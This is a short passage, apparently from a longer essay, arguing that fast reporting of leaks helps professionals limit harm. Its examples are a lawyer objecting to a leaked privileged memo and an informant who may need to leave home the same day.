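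Reporting leaks quickly would also help professionals limit the damage. The woman's lawyer could object to the memo's use before the employer relied on it, and acting quickly would strengthen the argument that the leak had not waived privilege. Some reports would have to arrive within hours, because an informant may need to leave home that day.
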